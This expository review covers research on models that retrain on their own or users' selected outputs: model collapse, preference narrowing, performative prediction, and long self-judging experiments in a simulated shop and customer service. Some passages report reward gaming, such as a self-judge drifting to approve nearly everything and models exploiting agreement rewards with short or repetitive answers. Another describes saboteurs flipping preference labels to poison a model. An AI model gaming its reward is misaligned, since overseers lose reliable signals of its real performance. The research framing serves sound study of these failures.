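The share stops changing at 64%, the positive solution of p² − 0.25p − 0.25 = 0. From 50%, it rises to 58%, 62% and 63%, then levels off. A model that has already reached 97% falls back to 64% in about five rounds, so the human data can also restore variety. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives a general formula for many candidates, which gives the same result.

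| Human share of each round's data | Where the chatty share settles |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 25% | 78% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 90% | 52% |

In this example, using half human data has the same effect as a single run with a KL penalty and β of about 1.2. But with half human data, no kind of answer can fall below half its share in the human set. A KL penalty protects rare answers much less, because dropping a kind of answer that makes up 1% of the reference model's output incurs a penalty of only about 0.01 × β.

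Ferbach and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the human data stays limited if users' picks make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of candidates (less than a quarter with four candidates). The 50-50 example with many candidates doesn't meet this condition but still settles, so the condition is stricter than necessary. In their test with two-thirds real photographs, the ten classes stayed roughly even while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

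### Model collapse without selection

A model that trains on its own outputs can narrow even when nobody selects among them. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this model collapse. Its main cause is chance. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's answers is a limerick, and the next version trains on a random sample of 1,000 answers. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains no limericks. If it contains none, a model that copies the sample perfectly will never write one again. Rare outputs tend to disappear first, and over repeated rounds the model is eventually left with only one output.

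Two other kinds of error can add to this. The model may be unable to represent its training data exactly, and training may not find the best fit. Both can also introduce outputs that the original model would never have produced.

From a 50-50 start, chance is equally likely to eliminate chatty or terse answers. It is also slow to eliminate common answers. With 1,000 samples a round, chance takes about 700 rounds to halve the expected variety, measured as p × (1 − p), whereas selection took the chatty share to 97% in five. More data slow down model collapse, but selection narrows a model even with unlimited data and perfect learning. Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that, under those conditions, a model that trains on its own unselected outputs does not change at all.

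Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later generation on text produced by the one before. When they included none of the original text, later generations became worse at predicting real articles. When they included a random 10% of it in each generation's training data, performance declined only slightly. However, those models also trained for ten passes through their data instead of five, so the original text may not explain the whole difference.

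Adding new data to the old instead of replacing it nearly eliminates the random losses. If one round's sample contains no limericks, earlier limericks are still in the pool, and each new batch makes up a smaller part of the total. In the example with 1,000 samples a round, the expected variety would never fall by more than 0.1%, however long the loop ran.

Adding each round's picks to a growing pool slows the narrowing but doesn't stop it. Suppose the pool starts with one batch of human answers, half of them chatty, and each round adds an equally large batch of picks. The chatty share reaches 72% after five rounds, compared with 97% without the pool, but it keeps rising and passes 90% after about 60 rounds because the human batch makes up less and less of the pool. To stop the narrowing, the team has to give human data a fixed share of every round's training data.

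A growing pool of training data also makes old mistakes harder to correct. Hardt considers a loop that has no selection and adds fresh human data every round. If half of the new data are human and the team discards everything older, the model's error halves each round and falls below a tenth of its starting value in four rounds. If the team keeps all the data, the same reduction takes roughly 100 rounds.

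### Saboteurs and users who disagree

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, study what happens when some of the people choosing outputs want to harm the model. Honest users' choices raise the average of their own e^reward in proportion to its variance. Saboteurs' choices change that average in proportion to the covariance between their e^reward and that of honest users. The average still rises if the two groups tend to like the same outputs, but it may fall if their tastes are opposed.

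The same mathematics applies to honest users who disagree. Suppose one group's picks would double the odds of chatty answers each round, and another group's would double the odds of terse ones. If the groups are equally large and users choose among many candidates, each style makes up half of the output. If 60% of users prefer chatty answers, the chatty share settles at 80%. If two-thirds prefer them, terse answers disappear, even though a third of users still want them.

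Wei and Zhang simulated sabotage by a company that pays people to make bad choices on a rival's image service. The rival's users ranked the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with planes first, and the attacker reversed 20% of the preference labels. When the attacker picked labels at random, the model still produced a fair number of the users' favourites, though results varied between runs. When the attacker picked the labels that would do the most damage if reversed, the model eventually produced mostly the least popular classes.

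Much of this damage came from repetition. After one round, the average score was 6.4 with honest picks and between 5.5 and 5.6 under the targeted attacks. An even mix of classes would score 5.5, so one round of attacks did little more than cancel the improvement that honest picks would have produced.

Adding real photographs moved the mix of classes closer to the mix in those photographs, but not closer to what users preferred. Human data can limit how far saboteurs move a model, but they cannot replace the honest preferences that the sabotage outweighed. The attack assumes that the company can learn from its own customers what the rival's users like, and that it knows how many of its false picks will reach the training data.

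### Models that train on each other's outputs

Models increasingly learn from text and pictures that other models produced. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that each train on real data and the outputs of both models. They prove that both models converge if real data make up a large enough share of each training set. The proof relies on assumptions about the loss function that large neural networks do not generally meet.

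More human selection brings a model that trains only on its own outputs closer to what its users like, but it can do the opposite when a second model supplies some of the training data. Zhang and colleagues trained two image models on CIFAR-10, one for simulated users who liked warm colours and one for those who liked cool colours. Each model trained on 8,000 pictures a round, half of them real and half selected. They then added 2,000 selected pictures to the warm model's data. The warm model's reward rose when no more than 30% of its generated data came from the cool model, but fell in a setting where that share was higher. The extra pictures also reduced the share of real data from 50% to 40%, which may explain part of the fall.

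The paper also gives a mathematical example in which human selection would improve a caption model trained alone, but makes it worse when an image model responds to its captions and influences the next ones. With the example's numbers, though, each exchange between the models multiplies some changes by about 1.6, so repeated retraining would never reach the calculated equilibrium. The colour experiment is therefore better evidence.

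Training on another model's outputs does not always affect how well a model performs its own task. In a third test, one small language model summarised long articles and another paraphrased short texts. Each model's score on its own task hardly changed, even when it trained only on data from the other.

### When the model changes the people who judge it

So far we have assumed that people's tastes stay fixed, but a model can change them. Someone who reads chatty answers every day may come to expect them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of models that influence the data they later learn from. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

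In their theory, each new model is the best fit to the data that the previous model brought about. Retraining has settled when a model is the best fit to the data that it brings about itself. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this happens, from any starting point, if:

sensitivity × smoothness / curvature < 1

Sensitivity is the most that the data can shift when the model's weights change by one unit. Smoothness measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the weights or the data change. Curvature measures how sharply the loss must rise as the weights move away from the best fit. Each retraining multiplies the distance between the current weights and the weights where retraining settles by at most sensitivity times smoothness divided by curvature. If that number is 0.5, no more than about 3% of the distance remains after five rounds.

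If users react too strongly to each new model, retraining can go back and forth forever. Suppose users who get long answers start to want short ones, and users who get short answers start to want long ones. Each new model suits the preferences that the last one created, but those preferences reverse as soon as the team releases it.

The losses of large neural networks usually lack the required curvature, so the theorem does not directly cover language models. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, repeated retraining is not guaranteed to settle if any of the three assumptions fails. It may still settle in practice.

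### A settled model can still be a bad one

One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, with numbers filled in, shows how little settling guarantees. Suppose a model predicts the percentage of people who will want chatty answers, and the prediction influences them:

actual percentage = 70 + 0.2 × (prediction − 50)

If the first prediction is 50%, the actual figure is 70%. The retrained model predicts 70%, which raises the actual figure to 74%, and with further retraining both settle at 75%. The prediction is then correct, so the team sees no sign of a problem in the data, although the model has caused part of the demand.

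A different model could have a smaller error than the settled one. A model that predicted 83% would move the actual figure to about 77%. Its prediction would be too high, but its average squared error would be lower, because people who agree with each other are easier to predict. Minimising error can therefore favour models that make people more alike.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that when the data are not very sensitive to the model, retraining settles on a model close to the one with the smallest error. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the model with the largest error. This happens when sensitivity is more than half the limit for settling but still below it.

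Hardt is more optimistic about models that strongly influence what they predict. Suppose a video's watch time depends 90% on the model's prediction, because the platform promotes videos it expects to do well, and 10% on the video's quality. Each retraining removes a tenth of the gap between prediction and quality, so the gap halves in about seven rounds and eventually disappears. If the model's influence is even stronger, predictions can grow without limit, but a penalty on large predictions prevents this. With the penalty, the model ranks the videos correctly, although the predicted times may be wrong.

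This result holds only if part of people's behaviour is independent of the model. Video quality may meet that requirement. It is less clear that a taste for chatty answers does, since years of using an assistant could change it permanently.

### When tastes and models change together

Wei and colleagues combine selection with changing tastes. Their theory represents users' tastes as weights on the features of an output. After each round, these weights move a fixed fraction of the way towards the model's average output, and nothing pulls them back to where they started. The paper cites experiments in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's opinions, but these don't show how quickly tastes would change over many rounds.

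Without human data, almost any output can come to dominate what the model produces. Once it does, people come to like it more, and their picks increase its share further. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". Their proof covers only outputs that are already dominant. If the outputs share no features, the winner must already make up more than 87.5% of what the model produces, and users' tastes must already be close to it.

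Their CIFAR-10 experiment started with a roughly even mix of classes. When the simulated users initially preferred planes, the share of planes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. But the users' tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, so their initial tastes still had 82% of their weight at the end. Selection with fixed tastes would probably have produced much the same result, as it did for Ferbach and colleagues.

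When real photographs made up 90% of the training data, the classes stayed nearly even in both cases. Wei and colleagues prove that with enough human data, the model and its users always reach the same end point, wherever they started. The proof requires far more of it than the experiment did. For preferences as strong as those in the experiment, it would allow fewer than one generated picture in ten billion.

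Fixed human data can limit the narrowing even if tastes keep changing. In the chatty example, suppose users come to like chatty answers so much that their picks quadruple the odds of a chatty answer each round instead of doubling them. With half human data, the chatty share settles at 70% instead of 64%. However strong the preference becomes, the share can't pass 75%, because terse human answers make up a quarter of the training data. This works only if the human data stay independent of the model. If the team keeps replacing them with new writing by people who have grown used to chatty answers, the human data become chattier and the limit rises.

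A team can also choose human data to protect what selection would remove. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four unpopular image classes to make up at least 8% of the output after 20 rounds. With half real data, spread evenly across the ten classes, the four ended at 6% to 8%, all below the target. With 80% real data, they ended at 10% to 11%. A mix with more real data from the four classes met the target with only 33% real data overall, and cost about a third less than the 80% mix at the prices the researchers assumed. For a text model, a team would first have to work out which kinds of answer are disappearing, which is harder than counting the images in each class.

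## Experiments on long runs of self-training

Most experiments on repeated training stop after a few rounds, too early to show a slow decline. *Learning through Discernment*, by Sirisilp Kongsilp, covers 127 runs in which small models retrain every night on their own work, for up to a year. In each run, a "judge" decides which of the day's attempts the model will learn from, and the experiments compare different judges.

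### One day and one night

The main model is a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. Its original weights never change, and training adjusts only a small set of added weights. In four of the five experiments, the model works in WebShop, a simulated online shop, here with 1,000 products. Each day has five steps:

1. The model attempts 30 shopping requests. It can search and click for up to 15 steps, and the attempt ends when it buys something.
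2. A simulated user reacts to each attempt.
3. The judge accepts some attempts as lessons. After a rejection, the model usually gets one retry with a hint, and a successful retry also becomes a lesson.
4. At night, the model trains to reproduce the actions in its lessons. It also trains with DPO on pairs made of a failed attempt and its successful retry.
5. In the morning, the model takes an exam of 50 requests that it never trains on. The score, out of 100, measures how well its purchases match the requests.

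Each night's training replays the 150 most recent examples. Every step of an attempt is one example, so 150 examples cover about 40 to 50 lessons. A model that earns 20 lessons a day replaces all of them within two or three days, while one that earns two a day trains on each lesson for about three weeks.

### Models that judged themselves

The first experiment compared four judges with no training, using five 14-day runs for each. The models started with a score of about 13.

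| Judge | What it goes by | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score for the purchase | 63 |
| Stated verdict | Whether the user clearly praised the result, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | Its own actions and what it bought | 27 |
| The model itself, with the user's words | The same, plus what the user said | 23 |
| No training | – | 14 |

By day 7, the models that judged themselves without the user's words had reached 55, close to the 62 reached by models trained on true outcomes. Over the next week, every self-judging run got worse, whether or not it used the user's words. In a separate experiment, five models that judged themselves with the user's words continued for a year. Their average peaked at 52 around day 6, fell to 15 by day 14 and ended at 5. A single model trained on true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64 from the second week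 to the end of the year. Kongsilp also tried adding weights in ways that should protect earlier learning, but the self-judging models still declined.

The models learned a simple behavior, which was to buy something before running out of steps. Before training, they bought something on only 19% of exam requests and usually ran out of steps on the rest. After two weeks of training scored by the true outcome, they bought something on 99%, but their purchases matched the requests no better than before. In the runs that collapsed, the models had almost stopped buying. A more complex skill might improve or decay differently.

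### Mistaking politeness for success

Kongsilp next tried using a second small model, the "reader", as the judge, with its weights frozen so that the first model's training could not change it. The reader receives the user's request and reaction, but not what the first model did, and it can accept an attempt, reject it or abstain. When users said plainly whether the purchase was right, the average score on day 14 was 40 with the first version of the reader and 16 with self-judging. There were only five runs of each, so the gap could be due to chance.

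The next experiment used more realistic users, who sometimes moved on without comment or politely thanked the model as they gave up. One user asked for men's size 6.5 loafers under $60. The model bought nothing, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. A second version of the reader gave this attempt the top score with 92% confidence. Three of the five runs trained on one to three such failures on the first night, fell to 0 to 3 points the next day and never recovered. The other two reached 55 and 57 by day 14.

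The third version first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and abstains if it is not. On reactions recorded in the earlier runs, it misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. This comparison favours the third version, because Kongsilp built it after seeing the failure and included an almost identical reaction in its labelling guide.

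In live use, four of the five runs with the third version scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored by models trained on true outcomes. The fifth fell to 0 after it learned, on the first night, from a single example of giving up. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, no better than models that judged themselves.

### When customers cannot see the result

Even a perfect reader of the user's reactions can learn only what the user knows. In the last experiment, models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters handled customer-service requests from τ²-bench, a benchmark where success depends on changes to a database that the customer never sees. One simulated customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent did not complete the task, but the customer thanked it, and the reader accepted the attempt with 99% confidence.

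The reader had understood the customer correctly, but the customer was wrong about the result. Overall, 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. After 30 days, the larger model's success rate across all exam tasks had fallen from 23% to 4%.

Training the larger model on true outcomes also lowered its overall success rate, from 23% to 13%. Every training example was correct, but nearly three-quarters came from airline tasks, where the model already succeeded most often. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its score on telecom tasks, which were not in the training data, fell from 32% to 10%. Training only on successes may therefore have improved the model at what it already did well and made it worse at other tasks. The evidence is limited because there were only three runs per condition and no untrained model for comparison.

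### Wrong lessons and scarce lessons

Across 97 of the shopping runs, models with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons in the first 14 days tended to score lower on day 14 (correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has already stopped buying produces only failures for the judge to accept. Without the runs trained on true outcomes, the correlation was −0.61.

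The first night is easier to interpret because all the models start at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a reader, seven trained on a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended at 0 to 3. None of the other 13 ended that low. A reader accepted at most six attempts on the first night, so one wrongly accepted attempt could make up much of the training data.

Only 2% to 10% of the lessons in the third reader's four good runs were failures, so wrong lessons do not explain why those runs faded. These models got about two lessons a day because users seldom gave a clear verdict, while models trained on true outcomes got about 20. Kongsilp does not settle on a cause, since earlier runs with even fewer lessons had kept their gains for 14 days. But under the replay rule, a model with two lessons a day trains on each of them about 20 times, and the damage from this repetition could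 take more than two weeks to appear. Limiting a model trained on true outcomes to two lessons a day would show whether having so few lessons causes the fading.

The decline of self-judging models is also only partly explained. Between 17% and 47% of their lessons were failures, but within this group that share poorly predicted which runs ended badly. Retries and DPO pairs may also have contributed, since the self-judging models trained on them and the models trained on true outcomes did not.

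Larger models may judge their own work better and decay more slowly. Because all the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the shoppers, the experiments cannot show how often real people thank a model for a failure. The exact timing, such as a week of gains before the decline, is unlikely to carry over to other products, but the danger of training on thanks from people who cannot check the result is more general.

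### Self-rewarding models

Earlier studies of models that judge themselves had more encouraging results, but their training runs were much shorter. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues first used a few thousand human-made examples to teach a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer prompts and score answers. The model then wrote four answers to each prompt and scored them out of 5. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair for DPO, and the trained model wrote and scored the next batch. These later rounds needed no new human labels.

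*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and added a step in which the model compares its own judgements and trains on the better ones. The table shows how often each model's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2.0. The Llama 3 figures are adjusted for answer length, so they are not directly comparable with the Llama 2 figures.

| Self-judged rounds completed | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3, also training its judgement |
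|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 15.4% | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 20.4% | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | – | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | – | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The Llama 2 model also became a slightly better judge, as its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. But its answers more than doubled in length, which may have helped its win rate. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off, and in the Llama 3 experiment, ordinary self-rewarding gained only 0.6 points in the fourth round.

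Training the model's judgement prolonged the gains but made its scores less useful. When the model compared two of its own judgements, it preferred the one with the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63% a round earlier. The average score it gave to a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. As more answers get nearly full marks, the scores become less useful for telling which answer is better. The team trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

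In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a Llama 3 model's win rate rose to 21.8% in the second self-judged round and fell to 16.9% in the third. The researchers suspected that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to the drop.

A model that shares its weights with its judge can earn more reward either by writing better answers or by approving worse ones. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes how lenient judging can take over until the model approves almost everything. Without a safeguard against this, a model's score on IFEval, the test of following precise instructions, fell by about 19 points over 400 training steps.

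### Rewards from agreement and confidence

On problems with a single correct answer, a model can also reward itself without writing any judgements. It answers each problem many times and treats the most common answer as correct. *SeRL* (2025) explains the limit on one round of this training. If single answers are right 60% of the time and the most common answer is right on 75% of problems, training can raise the accuracy of single answers on those problems to at most 75%. Another round helps only if the most common answer has also become more accurate.

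*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows why such training strengthens whatever the model already prefers. With a KL penalty of weight β, each full round of training against this reward would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), much as users' picks multiply the odds of their favourites. With β at 1, an answer that starts at 40% would reach 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds, whether it is right or wrong. In a related experiment, the team rewarded a model for confidence and trained it on 25 problems, one at a time. Its most likely answer changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, in only three cases.

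The team compared five rewards based on agreement or confidence. Accuracy rose at first, and with majority voting it matched the accuracy from training on true answers, as it had in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. Some rewards led models to write very short answers, and others led them to repeat themselves. Even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 training steps, or four passes through the data.

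The exception was training on very few problems. Models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while those trained on 512 or more learned to exploit the reward. He and colleagues think a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally. This makes the method useful for briefly adapting a model to a particular set of problems, but not for a loop that keeps taking in new ones.

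### Which outside checks prolong the gains

An outside check adds information that the model does not have. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) tested this on a small task in which the model had to find the hidden rule behind a sequence. The model reached about 54% accuracy on new parts of the sequence when it trained only on evidence it had generated itself, compared with 99% when an independent test checked its proposed rules.

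Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, explain how training a model on its own verified solutions can sustain itself. A model that solves 20% of 1,000 problems gets 200 correct solutions to learn from. If this raises its success rate to 40%, it gets 400 in the next round. The gains eventually level off, though starting with easy problems and moving to harder ones can help under some conditions.

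An accurate check does not always have to run at every step. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models with a checker that made systematic mistakes, replacing it with a perfect one at some steps. When the faulty checker alone had only stalled progress, using the perfect one every tenth step restored most of the lost progress, but when the faulty one had caused a collapse, the perfect one was needed every second step to prevent it. A team that pays for only occasional expert checks therefore needs to know how harmful its usual judge's mistakes are.

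A solution can reach the right answer because two arithmetic mistakes cancel out, and a model that trains on it learns both mistakes. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) reports that checking the steps as well as the answer kept training more stable, although a strict check leaves few examples in the early rounds. With no check, a measure of similarity among the model's outputs doubled from 0.32 to 0.64.

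Self-training can collapse even when every answer is checked correctly. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems and rewarded it only when its code passed the tests. In one long run, its success rate rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. A penalty for moving away from earlier weights did not prevent such collapses.

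Stopping each stage near the peak and starting the next from the best checkpoint helped. After ten stages of up to 20 steps each, the model's average success rate was 22.2%, compared with 11.8% without early stopping. A different reinforcement learning algorithm, which scores each answer relative to others for the same problem, reached 20.7% without early stopping. Combining this algorithm with early stopping gave only 17.0%, because one of the three runs collapsed in the last stage.

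Kongsilp's shopping model, by contrast, kept its gains for a year when trained on true outcomes. Kongsilp trained it to imitate successful attempts at an easy task, while Lin used reinforcement learning on hard problems. The training method and the task may therefore matter as much as the check.

### Habits that spread through conversation history

A check on the model's answers can also miss habits that come from its prompts. In the emoji test on Meta's character model, emoji use more than doubled, which Nie and colleagues attributed to copying from earlier turns. The reward model could not detect emojis, so using them could not directly lower the reward, and nothing discouraged the copying.

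The test does not rule out other explanations, such as the reward model favouring an excited tone that usually comes with emojis. A matching run with emojis removed from the earlier turns would have separated the two explanations, but the team does not report such a run.

If copying is the cause, stock phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" can also pass from one version to the next through logged chats. Meta's team wrote a program that removes many repeated phrases and repairs broken formatting, and ran it on the fine-tuning data and the prompts for reinforcement learning. Repetitive phrases in live traffic fell by 60%, though this does not show how much of the drop came from cleaning the prompts.

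Before training, a team can test whether the model copies emojis from its own earlier replies. The team takes a few hundred logged conversations, makes a second version of each with the emojis removed from those replies, and has the current model answer both versions. If the model uses far more emojis when answering the originals, the team should clean its prompts as well as correct its reward model.
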